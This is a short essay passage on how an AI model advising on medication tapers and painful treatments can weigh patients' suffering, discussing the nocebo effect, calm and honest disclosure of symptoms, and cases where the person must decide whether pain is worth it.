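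A warning can also make people feel worse. In the *nocebo effect*, people develop symptoms, or notice them more, because they expect to. Their suffering is real, even though the warning added to it. In drug trials, people taking a dummy pill often report the side effects researchers warned them about. Worrying about anxiety and poor sleep, two common symptoms of withdrawal, can easily bring them on.

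Patients' reports are harder to use if expecting a terrible taper makes it worse, because their ratings will then include some suffering that the expectation caused. A model that learns from those ratings and passes them on could lead other patients to expect the same. Researchers could measure the effect of expectation by giving patients on the same taper differently worded but equally accurate information, then comparing their ratings.

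The usual reply is that a model can take suffering more seriously without dwelling on it. It can fully consider how hard withdrawal will be when it chooses the pace of a taper, and still describe the symptoms and what will help briefly and calmly. For example, it could say, "Most people sleep badly for a week or two, and we can slow down if it gets worse." The extra weight on suffering changes the timing and the relief offered, but not the goal.

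This is a good answer for many tapers, injections and operations. It doesn't justify hiding a serious risk, because people need to know what they are agreeing to, and a patient who wasn't warned about a symptom may mistake it for a new illness. A model can ask how much detail someone wants, but it should always mention the symptoms that require urgent help.

The reply also depends on there being some relief to offer or some time to spare. Some cancer treatments work only at a dose that makes people very ill, and a pet that is dying in pain can't wait until its owner feels ready. Adjusting the plan can't make these choices easier, so the model has to say plainly that the option will hurt and let the person decide whether it is worth it.
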